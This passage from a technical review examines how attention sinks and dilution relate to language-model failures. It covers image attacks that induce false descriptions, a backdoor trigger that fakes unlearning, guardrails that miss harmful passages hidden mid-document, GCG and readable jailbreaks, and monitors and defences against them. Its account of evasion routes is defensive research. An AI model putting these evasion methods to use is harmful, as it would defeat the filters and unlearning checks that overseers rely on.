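Here $p_{t,u}$ is the probability that token $u$ comes next at position $t$. Before Llama 2 70B produced memorised text, its entropy rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens. When the model only kept repeating or drifted into nonsense, any rise was typically smaller and shorter. A monitor could therefore watch for this signal without reading attention. But Ko and colleagues stress that high entropy doesn't always lead to a leak, so the monitor would raise some false alarms.

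### Images that draw out false descriptions

Sinks can also form in text the model is writing. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied open models that describe images. The descriptions tend to begin accurately and then mention things that aren't in the picture. Around the point where these errors begin, a token often becomes a sink for the words that follow. In LLaVA-1.5, up to 73.5% of these sinks were tokens with little meaning, such as punctuation marks and articles. Wang and colleagues suspect that the sink stores a partial, misleading summary of the input, and that the model then relies on this summary more than on the image.

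Their attack makes small changes to an image's pixels. It adjusts them until one token in the description attracts more attention and its hidden state resembles the average of the input more closely. GPT-4 then checked each sentence of the description against human annotations of the image. The table gives the percentage of sentences with false content when no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255:

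| Model | Original image | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9 | 60.9 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6 | 57.4 | 65.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1 | 58.7 | 64.6 |
| Shikra | 53.0 | 51.8 | 56.3 |

The attack added 3 to 6 percentage points to error rates that were already above 50%. With a limit of 2 instead of 8, its advantage over random noise disappeared in two models. In MiniGPT-4, noise raised the error rate by 5.2 points and the attack raised it by 3.3, while in Shikra both raised it by 3.1. The altered images also raised the share of words with false content by about 3 to 5 points in GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two commercial models that Wang and colleagues couldn't inspect.

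These results don't show that the sinks cause the extra errors. The altered pixels may also make the image harder for the model to interpret, and no experiment removes the sink while keeping the altered image. The closest experiment tested OPERA, a defence that penalises a candidate description when attention piles up on one of its tokens. On original images, OPERA lowered MiniGPT-4's rate of false sentences from 58.1% to 43.7%, which suggests that sinks contribute to ordinary errors. But even with OPERA, the attack raised the rate to 59.0%. Wang and colleagues think that OPERA recognises natural sinks better than those an attacker induces. The attack may instead do much of its damage without sinks.

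A monitor with access to the attention weights could detect these sinks, but they also appear in descriptions of unaltered images. Wang and colleagues tried stopping the description just before a sink appeared. This reduced false content but made the descriptions 45% shorter and lowered their quality scores by 64%.

### Triggers that restore erased knowledge

Developers sometimes train a model to forget particular knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book, which is called unlearning. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a dishonest developer could fake unlearning by building in a backdoor, a hidden phrase that brings the knowledge back.

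They used ICLM-7B, a model that had been trained on the Harry Potter books. During unlearning, they added a short, innocuous phrase to copies of 10% of the examples that the model was supposed to forget, and trained it to keep answering those copies as before. An extra training term controlled the length of the value vectors at the first few positions. Without the phrase, these lengths had to match those of an honestly unlearned model, and with it those of the original. This made the backdoor harder to notice and more reliable. The scores below measure how well the model reproduces passages from the books and how well it answers questions about them:

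| Model | Reproducing passages | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.7 | 45.8 |
| Honestly unlearned | 0.0 | 23.9 |
| Backdoored, without the phrase | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| Backdoored, with the phrase | 90.7 | 55.5 |
| Backdoored, with the phrase and attention to the first eight tokens blocked | 0.1 | 40.8 |

The phrase worked better at the start of the prompt, where sinks normally form, than in the middle or at the end. Its position made little difference in ordinary backdoor attacks that don't involve unlearning.

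Shang and colleagues regard the last row as direct evidence that sinks are a key mechanism of the backdoor. But the phrase begins immediately after the start token, so blocking attention to the first eight tokens also hides much of the phrase. We would expect that to disable any backdoor, even one that didn't rely on a sink. Blocking those tokens also raised the question score from 24.4 to 32.9 when the phrase was absent, so it weakened the unlearning itself. The effect of position is better evidence that sinks play a role, but it doesn't isolate them either. A more convincing test would block only the start token and leave the phrase visible.

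Standard checks of unlearning don't include the trigger phrase, so they miss the backdoor. Shang and colleagues compared prompts with and without the phrase and found that it markedly increased the backdoored model's attention to the opening positions. But an inspector would need to know the phrase to make this comparison. A monitor that ignored the first few positions to avoid false alarms from ordinary sinks would also ignore the positions where this trigger works best.

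### Sinks as a training signal

Sinks may also help defenders. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and even a small share of harmful examples can undo the model's safety training. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this by controlling the sinks during fine-tuning.

For each head $h$, they measure the average attention $s_h$ that the sink receives from other tokens. They do this on harmful requests followed by harmful answers, and on harmful requests followed by refusals. The difference between the two is the head's *sink divergence* $d_h$. The method adds a penalty for positive divergence to the usual training loss $f(w)$:

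$$d_h = s_h(\text{harmful answers}) - s_h(\text{refusals}), \qquad \min_w\; f(w)+\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\max(0,d_h)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal H$ is the set of all heads, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for a head is zero unless its sink is stronger on harmful answers than on refusals.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. The model gave unsafe answers to 27.6% of malicious requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 14.8% with the best of six rival defences and 8.9% with Surgery. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 68.5% with Surgery and 64.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Surgery increased training time from 0.19 to 0.24 hours and memory use by about 5%. Its advantage was smaller in Gemma 2 9B, where the rate of unsafe answers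 was 8.2% with Surgery and 9.5% with the best rival, which had higher accuracy.

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 cut Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 25.0% to 10.7%, so the penalty clearly has an effect, but this doesn't prove that sinks cause harmful behaviour. The penalty also exposes the model to pairs of harmful answers and refusals, and the model could learn to tell them apart in ways that change the sinks only as a side effect. As further evidence, Liu and colleagues report that the number of heads with positive divergence increased when the share of harmful training data rose from 0 to 50% under one rival defence, but only from 553 to 580. They also disabled heads after fine-tuning. According to the figure caption and their main argument, switching off heads with positive divergence made the model less harmful, but another passage in the paper gives the opposite result.

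Surgery works during training and doesn't detect attacks on a running model. Sink divergence compares known harmful answers with known refusals, so a monitor couldn't calculate it for a single incoming prompt.

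## Long inputs and safety filters that miss harmful passages

Attention can also fail on long, ordinary text. Attention weights add up to 1, so as an input grows, the total is divided among more tokens, and the tokens that matter may get too little. This dilution is a particular problem for *guardrails*, separate models that label a chat model's prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. A guardrail that recognises a harmful request when it appears alone often misses the same request in the middle of a long document.

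### Why longer inputs dilute attention

Suppose one relevant token scores $d$ points higher than each of $n-1$ other tokens, whose scores are all equal. The softmax formula then gives the relevant token a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+n-1}$$

With a margin of $d=5$, the weight is about 0.13 at $n=1{,}000$ and 0.0015 at $n=100{,}000$, although no token's score has changed. Solving for $d$ gives the margin that keeps the weight at a chosen level:

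$$d = \log(n-1)+\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Keeping half of the weight requires a margin of 6.9 at 1,000 tokens and 11.5 at 100,000, an increase of about 2.3 points each time the text becomes ten times longer.

This calculation covers one head and one relevant token, with the same margin at every length and equal scores for all competitors. Trained models may do better. Many irrelevant tokens score far below the strongest competitors, so thousands of them may hardly matter. A relevant passage usually has many tokens, and different heads can pick up different parts of it. A model trained on long texts can also learn larger margins.

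Theorists have calculated the factor by which a model must multiply all its attention scores to keep the highest ones distinct from the rest as the number of tokens, $n$, grows. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) finds that if scores follow a bell curve, the gaps between the highest ones shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so the scores must be multiplied by $\sqrt{\log n}$ to compensate. In models that treat tokens as points in space, it finds a factor of $\log n$. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives a factor of $n^{2/(D-1)}$ for random tokens in $D$ dimensions, because more of them land close to the query's direction as the text grows. This factor grows slowly when $D$ is large. With 128 dimensions, a text 100 times longer needs scores only about 8% larger.

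Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain that such results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how many competitors lie within a given distance of the top score. Depending on that number, the required factor can be $\sqrt{\log n}$, $\log n$ or even $(\log n)^2$. Training can delay dilution but can't prevent it. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, show that if scores stay within fixed bounds, the entropy of softmax attention approaches that of an even spread as the text grows without limit.

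### Harmful passages in harmless text

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 guardrails on passages hidden in longer text. They took harmful and harmless passages from 17 safety benchmarks and added Wikipedia text until each input had one of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. They first screened the Wikipedia text with several guardrails and discarded every piece that any of them marked unsafe. They placed the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. A guardrail passed if it gave the whole input the passage's original label.

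On average, the guardrails caught 76% of harmful passages at 256 words and 25% at 32,768 words. (Two of them have a strict and a loose setting, and these averages use the strict one.) The size of the drop varied greatly:

| Guardrail | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
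| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

Average accuracy on harmless passages rose by only 1.3 percentage points, so long inputs mainly caused missed attacks. Some models also stopped working properly. At the longest length, WildGuard gave no readable verdict on 40% of inputs, which count as errors in the test.

Guardrails missed harmful passages most often in the middle of the input, where detection at 16,384 words was 31 points lower than at the start or end. Detection was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with filler on the same topic as the passage than with random filler, so an attacker would do better with unrelated text. When Chen and colleagues tested six of the guardrails with conversations, source code or Chinese text as filler, detection also fell by 33 to 41 points.

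Long inputs might be difficult for reasons other than dilution, such as a limit on how much text a model can handle. To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues filled inputs with copies of the harmful passage instead of Wikipedia text, so the inputs grew but remained entirely harmful. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a drop of 51 points when the filler was harmless. Dilution therefore seems to be the main cause. The comparison may understate the effect of length, though, because each extra copy gives the guardrail another chance to detect the harm.

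### Where the attention went

In six of the guardrails, Chen and colleagues measured attention from the last token of the input, where the model produces its verdict. They averaged the weights over all heads and layers and divided them among the harmful passage, the filler and everything else, which includes the start token, the guardrail's instructions and the chat template. As length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, the passage's share fell by a factor of 3 to 5. The filler's share rose, mostly by drawing attention from the passage, while the share of everything else, including the usual sinks, fell only slightly in most models.

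Attention spread evenly over the passage and the filler would have cut the passage's share about 128-fold. The actual drop was three- to fivefold, so these models resist dilution fairly well, but even that drop coincided with many wrong verdicts. As the passage lost attention, the guardrails' "unsafe" score also fell relative to their "safe" score. When copies of the passage filled the input instead, its share of attention rose with length and the scores showed no general shift towards "safe".

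Chen and colleagues tested whether lost attention causes the misses by changing the guardrails' attention in inputs of 8,192 words or more. Hiding the filler raised detection of harmful passages from 47.8% to 70.2%. The researchers then selected the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the harmful passage over the filler. Multiplying these heads' attention to the passage by eight, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1, raised detection by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads didn't help. Attention in the selected heads therefore affects detection, but strengthening it recovered only a small part of the loss.

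In a control test, Chen and colleagues hid the harmful passage and left some harmless filler visible, and the guardrails still labelled 24% of inputs unsafe. Some of the original detections were therefore probably not reactions to the harmful passage.

Long harmless reasoning can also weaken a chat model's refusals. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that a model's internal refusal signal for harmful requests faded as the model reasoned for longer about an unrelated puzzle.

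### Repairs that need no retraining

Chen and colleagues propose two ways to improve existing guardrails. *Chunking* splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guardrail on each and flags the input if any piece looks unsafe. *Sharpening* divides the attention scores in the selected heads by a number below 1 to increase the differences between them. It needs no labels showing where the harmful passage is, because these heads already give such passages more attention. The settings come from a lookup table, based on the input's length and whether it is a prompt or a reply. If the guardrail classifies the full input as unsafe, that result is kept.

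The table shows averages for six guardrails. A guardrail's F1 score is high only if it catches most harmful inputs and most of the inputs it flags are harmful.

| | No repair | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score on passages in Wikipedia text | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| False-positive rate on the same test | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Many-shot jailbreaks caught | 73.6% | 100% | 79.8% |
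| Harmful requests in long, model-written text caught | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Tokens processed at 32,768 words | 1× | 2.94× | 1.76× |

A many-shot jailbreak puts a long series of harmful sample dialogues before the actual request. YuFeng-XGuard caught only 11% of these attacks, because in 88% of cases the samples led it to write something other than a verdict. Chunking the input raised the detection rate to 100%. These attacks are easy to detect this way because harmful dialogues fill most of the prompt and any one of them can trigger the filter.

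The increase in false alarms follows from the rule that one suspicious piece is enough. If a guardrail wrongly flags a share $p$ of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags a document of $N$ pieces with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

An error rate of 0.2% per piece gives an error rate of 64% for a document of 512 pieces. In the experiment, 64-word pieces produced a false-positive rate of 75% at the longest length, and 512-word pieces produced 35%. The harmless passages come from safety benchmarks, some of which contain deliberately borderline requests, so the rates on everyday traffic may be lower. Larger pieces reduce false alarms but allow more dilution within each one. The filter could also miss a request that looks harmful only when its parts appear together, if a cut separates them.

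The gains were concentrated in weak guardrails. Averaged over five tests, chunking improved NemotronGuard V3's scores by 40 points, Qwen3Guard's by less than 2 and PolyGuard's not at all. The lookup table contributed little, since one fixed chunking setting raised the six-guardrail average over these tests from 61.8 to 82.2 and the full method reached 83.6. Chunking works with any guardrail, but sharpening requires access to the model's attention.

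### Finding one document among 10,000

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, observed a much more extreme case of dilution. They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a collection of documents and a question, then output the four-digit code of the document that answers the question. The training collections held 256 documents, and the test collections held up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

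On MS MARCO, a standard set of search questions, BlockSearch chose the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents, 43.8% from 2,500 and 0.2% from 10,000. The researchers looked for the cause in layer 19, where the model determines the first digit of its answer. Instead of using raw attention weights, they divided the length of the vector that the right document added by the length of the layer's total attention output. The median ratio fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000. The total output shrank by only 36%, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents.

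Some heads still ranked the right document first when the layer's combined scores no longer did. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads ranked it first for 33% of questions, while the combined scores did so for only 6%. With 10,000 documents, at least one head ranked it first for only 8% of questions.

A larger collection is also harder to search because it contains more documents that almost answer the question, so dilution doesn't explain all of the decline in accuracy. On the same collections, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 20.2% for a conventional search system, which represents each document and question as a single vector and compares them. Gollapudi and colleagues also tested Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model without special training for the task, and its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. They take this as a sign that the collapse isn't specific to BlockSearch. But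 Gemini ended up close to the conventional system, so the harder search may explain most of its decline.

### When one strong distractor wins

Dilution is the combined effect of many weak competitors. A single irrelevant passage can also draw attention away from the relevant one if it scores higher, which is more likely in a longer text. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on accuracy for this case in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*.

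In their model, $N$ distractors have independent scores from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the relevant item scores at most $\gamma$. Suppose the model needs to give the relevant item at least half of the attention, and otherwise answers correctly with probability at most $a_0$. One distractor with a score above $\gamma$ is enough to push the relevant item below half. Accuracy therefore has an upper limit:

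$$A_N \le a_0+(1-a_0)\,\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)^N$$

Here $\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)$ is the probability that a given distractor scores below $\gamma$. If $\gamma = 3\sigma$, the chance that no distractor exceeds it is 87% with 100 distractors, 26% with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000. Accuracy stays high only if $\gamma$ grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

That growth is necessary but not sufficient, because in the same model the sum of the distractors' exponentials grows in proportion to $N$. A relevant score that grows only with $\sqrt{\log N}$ may be higher than every distractor's score and still receive less attention weight than the distractors combined.

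Ghaffari and colleagues measured how much attention Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B gave to each distractor sentence and found that the values didn't follow the bell curve that the prediction assumes. In Llama, however, the highest standardised value was within 7% of the predicted $\sqrt{2\log N}$ for 20, 50 and 100 sentences.

Their most striking experiment asked Gemma 3 4B for a secret code that appeared in one sentence among 50 distractors. Some of the distractors were decoys, worded exactly like the true sentence but with a different number. Accuracy fell steeply after the first one or two decoys, which Ghaffari and colleagues consider evidence that a few strong competitors matter more than length. But a decoy that differs only in its number makes the question ambiguous. The last row shows how often a random choice among the candidate codes would be right:

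| Decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's accuracy | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 0% |
| Random choice | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 2% |

With only 15 trials per column, Gemma's results are hard to distinguish from guessing, so they don't show that a decoy drew attention away from a sentence the model could otherwise have identified.

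A fairer experiment used a text of about 20,000 tokens containing 300 records, and questions with one correct answer, such as the name of a particular character's castle. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated. When all records had the same wording but described different characters, accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude and 96.7% for GPT-4.1. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, but 35% of its calls had failed for technical reasons. Distractors worded like the target record can therefore cause errors even when the length stays the same, but the effect was modest.

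When harmless text dilutes attention, the instruction loses weight to many tokens, none of which gains much, whereas a strong distractor draws a large share to one passage. A detector that measures only the instruction's share could therefore mistake a long, harmless web page or tool output for an attack.

### What each remedy can fix

The difference also determines which remedies help. This example compares three ways of turning the same 1,000 token scores into weights. The relevant token scores 5, the decoy scores 6, and the other 998 tokens score 0.

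| Weights | Softmax | Softmax with doubled scores | Entmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant token, without a decoy | 0.13 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Relevant token, with a decoy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| The decoy itself | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Sharper attention solves the problem of many weak competitors, but it barely helps against a decoy with a higher score, because it gives that decoy most of the weight. An attacker who can write a high-scoring passage would therefore also benefit from these remedies.

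*Length-aware softmax* multiplies every score by $s\log n$, where $s$ is a constant. A margin of $d$ then gives the relevant token a weight of about $1/(1+n^{1-sd})$, which doesn't shrink towards zero as $n$ grows if $sd$ is at least 1. Gollapudi and colleagues trained a version of BlockSearch this way, and its accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to about 17%. A learned sink that absorbs surplus attention raised it only to 2.5%, because it doesn't increase the right document's attention relative to the others. Keeping only the 256 documents with the highest attention scores at layer 16 raised accuracy to 18.8%, close to the conventional system's 20.2%. Even with length-aware softmax, the right document received only 1.9% of layer 19's attention, up from 0.18%.

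*Entmax* replaces softmax with a formula that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero:

$$\alpha\text{-entmax}(z)_i=\max\big(0,\;(\alpha-1)z_i-\tau\big)^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is a setting above 1 that controls how readily weights become zero, and $\tau$ is a threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. The example above uses $\alpha=1.5$. Under softmax, adding a token always reduces the other tokens' weights, but under entmax, adding a token below the threshold leaves them unchanged.

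Vasylenko and colleagues trained models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested them on finding a fact in 16,000 tokens. Softmax succeeded 0.8% of the time, length-aware softmax 75.2% and plain entmax 1.2%. A version of entmax that also learns to scale scores with length reached 97.4%, so entmax's exact zeros were not enough without the right scaling. On a harder version of the task with 8,000 tokens, the best method succeeded only 25.4% of the time.

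Entmax can also work in larger models. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose relevant blocks of text, then applies softmax within those blocks. The paper converts existing models with up to 8 billion parameters to this method through further training. The largest scored 83.6 on the long-context benchmark RULER at 16,000 tokens while skipping about 75% of the attention computation, compared with 85.3 for full attention. But when it skipped around 90%, it scored 39.4 on HELMET, another long-context benchmark, compared with 47.7 for full attention.

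*Dilution-aware fine-tuning* changes how the model learns but keeps the softmax formula. In each training step of FocuSFT, the method of Pei and colleagues, a small set of temporary parameters first adapts to the current example. The model's own parameters then learn from the same example with the help of the temporary ones, which are then discarded. During training, prompt tokens can also attend to later prompt tokens, so the first token is no longer the only one visible to all the others.

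In their 4,096-token sample, the responses' attention to the prompt and tool results rose from 13.5% to 41.4% of the total, and attention to the sink fell from 30.1% to 0.06%. Accuracy on BABILong, which tests reasoning about facts scattered through long stories, rose from 70.2% to 84.4% at 4,000 tokens and from 33.2% to 42.8% at 32,000. Training took 1.71 times as long, but the finished model needs no more compute to run.

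The temporary parameters account for most of this improvement. Used alone, they raised accuracy at 4,000 tokens to 82.4%, while the change in visibility alone lowered it to 65.4%. The attention figures come from one example in the training setup, where prompt tokens can attend to later tokens. They don't show that the finished model spreads its attention this way in normal use, when each token can attend only to earlier ones.

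## Adversarial suffixes that take over the last tokens before the reply

A decoy sentence competes for attention because its wording matches the model's attention queries. Attackers can also use software to search for text that makes a model comply, and the result often looks like gibberish. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly replaces tokens in that string to make a compliant answer more likely. A GCG suffix sometimes also works on requests and models not used in the search.

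A filter for improbable text can catch such strings without any theory of how they work, but designing a monitor inside the model requires knowing which parts to watch. An early clue came from work on the *refusal direction*, a direction in a model's hidden states that is strongly active when the model is about to refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) picked out the eight attention heads that add most to this direction when a model reads a harmful request. These heads normally attend to the request. When an adversarial suffix followed it, they shifted their attention to the suffix and added much less to the refusal direction. The comparison was with a random suffix, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the shift.

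Arditi and colleagues chose those eight heads because of their role in refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues, who introduced the dominance score, looked at all the heads in a layer to find which route a suffix's influence takes through the model. They collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google, and tested them with 741 harmful requests. They then checked their main results on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

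### Blocking and copying

In these prompts, the harmful request comes first, then the suffix, then the template tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's reply. Because the suffix comes after the request, it can't change how the model represents the request. It can affect the reply either through the final template tokens, which can pick up information from the suffix and pass it on, or directly, when the tokens of the reply attend to the suffix.

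Ben-Tov and colleagues first blocked all attention from the final template tokens to the suffix. The attack then almost always failed, even though the second route was still open. So the attack depends on what happens at the few tokens just before the reply begins.

This result is not very surprising, because those template tokens largely determine how the reply starts. With the suffix hidden from them, only the harmful request is left to influence them, and the model has learned to refuse it. Blocking therefore has nearly the same effect as deleting the suffix. The result also shows that the reply tokens' own access to the suffix is rarely enough for the attack to succeed.

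In the second experiment, the researchers recorded what attention added to the final template tokens during a successful attack, then copied it into the same positions during a failed one. This usually made the failed attack succeed. Blocking this information had shown that it is necessary for the attack, and copying it showed that it is usually sufficient.

But the copied vectors contain everything that attention brings to those positions, including information from the request and the template. Copying them can't show how much of the effect comes from the suffix, so the third step was to divide the attention output among its sources.

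### How much the suffix contributes

The dominance score does this for one of the final template tokens in one layer. It compares a stretch's contribution $Y_T$ with the layer's total attention output $Y$, and one can also write it in terms of lengths and an angle:

$$D_T=\frac{\lVert Y_T\rVert}{\lVert Y\rVert}\cos\theta_T$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the angle between the stretch's contribution and the total. A stretch gets a high score if its contribution is long and points the same way as the total. A long contribution at right angles to the total scores zero.

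Here is an example with vectors of only two entries:

| Stretch of the prompt | Contribution | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (1, 2) | 0.25 |
| Suffix | (5, −1) | 0.70 |
| Everything else | (0, 1) | 0.05 |
| Total | (6, 2) | 1.00 |

The suffix's contribution vector is about 2.3 times as long as the request's, but its score is 2.8 times as high because it is more closely aligned with the total.

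Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance score of the other suffixes they compared, while the contribution of the harmful request shrank. The suffixes therefore reduced the influence of the request, and not only that of the template tokens, at the positions where refusal is determined.

Sinks don't distort the dominance score the way they distort attention weights, but the score treats all directions in the output vector equally, whereas refusal may depend on a small component of it. A stretch with a modest score could still switch off refusal if its contribution cancelled that component. The score also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which process the attention output further.

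### Stronger hijackers work on more requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues call a suffix more *universal* if it works on more requests, and found that more universal suffixes tend to be stronger hijackers. They measured this with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of the same items are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma2-2B, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.62, and 0.62 in Qwen2.5.

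If the two measures jointly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.55 means that the stronger hijacker of two randomly chosen suffixes is also the more universal one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The interval corresponds to a range of roughly 66% to 72%. This is good evidence that hijacking is part of what makes a suffix universal, but predicting how dangerous a particular suffix is from dominance alone would often give the wrong answer.

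A detector also has to catch suffixes that aren't universal, since a suffix that works once is enough for an attacker with a single harmful request. A threshold low enough to catch these narrower suffixes would also flag more harmless prompts, because many ordinary messages end with a short instruction that should strongly influence the reply, such as a request to answer in French or in a single sentence.

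The correlation was calculated only across adversarial suffixes, so it doesn't show how serious this trade-off is. Estimating an AUROC or a false-positive rate would require comparing the suffixes with harmless prompts. A detector could be perfect even if the correlation among attacks were zero, as long as every attack scored higher than every harmless prompt.

*Universal Suffix Attention Hijack*, an entry in the vulnerability database of the security company Promptfoo, describes a detector of this kind. It uses a calibration set of harmless and adversarial prompts to find the roughly 2% of heads whose dominance scores differ most between the two groups. At run time it computes the score only on those heads and blocks prompts with high scores. This should separate attacks from harmless prompts better than a whole-layer score, because most heads probably add noise. But the choice of heads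 depends on the attacks in the calibration set, and a different kind of suffix might work through other heads. Ben-Tov and colleagues don't report how often a detector based on dominance scores would flag harmless messages in a deployed chatbot.

### Scaling down the largest contributions

A defender can also use the finding to weaken attacks without flagging them. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe a method called hijacking suppression, which shrinks the largest 1% of the contributions that tokens in the user's message make to the final template tokens while the model runs. Promptfoo gives a tenth of the original size as an example setting and notes that the method ranks contributions by their attention scores. The method requires no retraining, and nobody has to locate the start of the suffix because the method covers the user's whole message.

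In the example above, shrinking the suffix's whole contribution to a tenth would cut its dominance score from 0.70 to 0.04 and raise the request's from 0.25 to 0.68. The template tokens would then mostly reflect the harmful request, and the model would be more likely to detect it.

The suppression cut attack success from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24% on the three models, relative reductions of 85%, 73% and 60%. Scores on tests of general ability fell by about 2 points or less. All three models start at 60% because the researchers built the test set with a fixed ratio of successful to failed attacks. The starting rate therefore does not show how often GCG works in practice or which model is easiest to attack. The reductions are still meaningful because each compares the same attacks with and without the defence.

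This is also the best causal evidence in the paper. Blocking hid the suffix completely, whereas suppression leaves 99% of the contributions untouched and still defeats most of the attacks, so the influence of a GCG suffix must be concentrated in a few very large contributions. Harmless prompts apparently rely on such large contributions much less, or the scores on ordinary tasks would have dropped more. Suppression would presumably do less to a suffix that spread its influence over many smaller contributions, so it may work less well against other attacks than against the ones that inspired it.

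Ben-Tov and colleagues also show that an attacker can use the same insight to make suffixes more universal.

### When suffix tokens become sinks

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* connects this behaviour to the sinks that form on start tokens and punctuation, and reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to becoming sinks for the tokens after them. In relative terms, amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered attack success by up to 84%. The 84% reduction is close to the best result of hijacking suppression, as one might expect if the two methods act on many of the same tokens.

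The sink on the first token adds too little to dominate anything, but a suffix sink evidently does add something. According to *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, these tokens cause small changes along the refusal direction, which build up from layer to layer until the signal to refuse is much weaker. The two accounts are compatible because small contributions can add up to a large effect if they all push the same way.

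A monitor that reads only attention weights can't readily distinguish a suffix sink from the harmless secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found. A monitor that also reads the value vectors might be able to, if the harmless sinks add as little as the start token does. Somebody would have to check that condition in models with secondary sinks.

### Readable jailbreaks lose sight of the request too

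GCG strings are peculiar, and most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot write ordinary sentences instead. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked for a common pattern in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each head $h$ in layer $l$, they added up the attention weight that the last token of the prompt gives to the harmful request. They did this once for the request on its own and once with the jailbreak text around it, and divided the second figure by the first:

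$$\text{ar}^{h,l}=\frac{p^{h,l}_{\text{with jailbreak}}}{p^{h,l}_{\text{request alone}}}$$

An attention rate of 0.3 means that the request keeps 30% of the weight it would get on its own.

The first experiment used 2,000 steps of GCG with a 60-token suffix on 100 harmful requests. In Gemma 2 9B, the median attention rate was about 0.8 at the start of the search and about 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so dilution by extra tokens can explain the initial drop to 0.8 but not the further drop to 0.3. The other three models showed the same pattern.

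Hu and colleagues then tested two attacks that use readable text. AutoDAN automatically searches for a framing in ordinary language, such as one that presents the request as part of a fictional scene. For the other attack, many-shot jailbreaking, they used eight sample dialogues per prompt. Neither attack provides a series of steps from failure to success, so they created one by replacing all of the jailbreak text with the letter "x", then half of it, a quarter, an eighth and finally none. The more of the original text remained, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received.

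Readable jailbreaks draw attention away from the request, but the experiment can't show that this is why they work. A run of the letter "x" means nothing, and almost any real text in its place might attract more attention. Restoring the jailbreak's words brings back both their meaning and a normal amount of competition for attention. A better comparison would put harmless sentences of the same length around the request. If the attention rate fell just as far and the model still refused, the loss of attention would be a side effect.

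Hu and colleagues also studied two existing defences. Token Highlighter, their own earlier method, weakens the tokens that seem most responsible for a jailbreak. SmoothLLM makes randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses to them. As the researchers strengthened either defence, attacks succeeded less often and attention to the request recovered. But both defences damage the jailbreak text, and we would expect damaged text to attract less attention regardless of why the attack failed.

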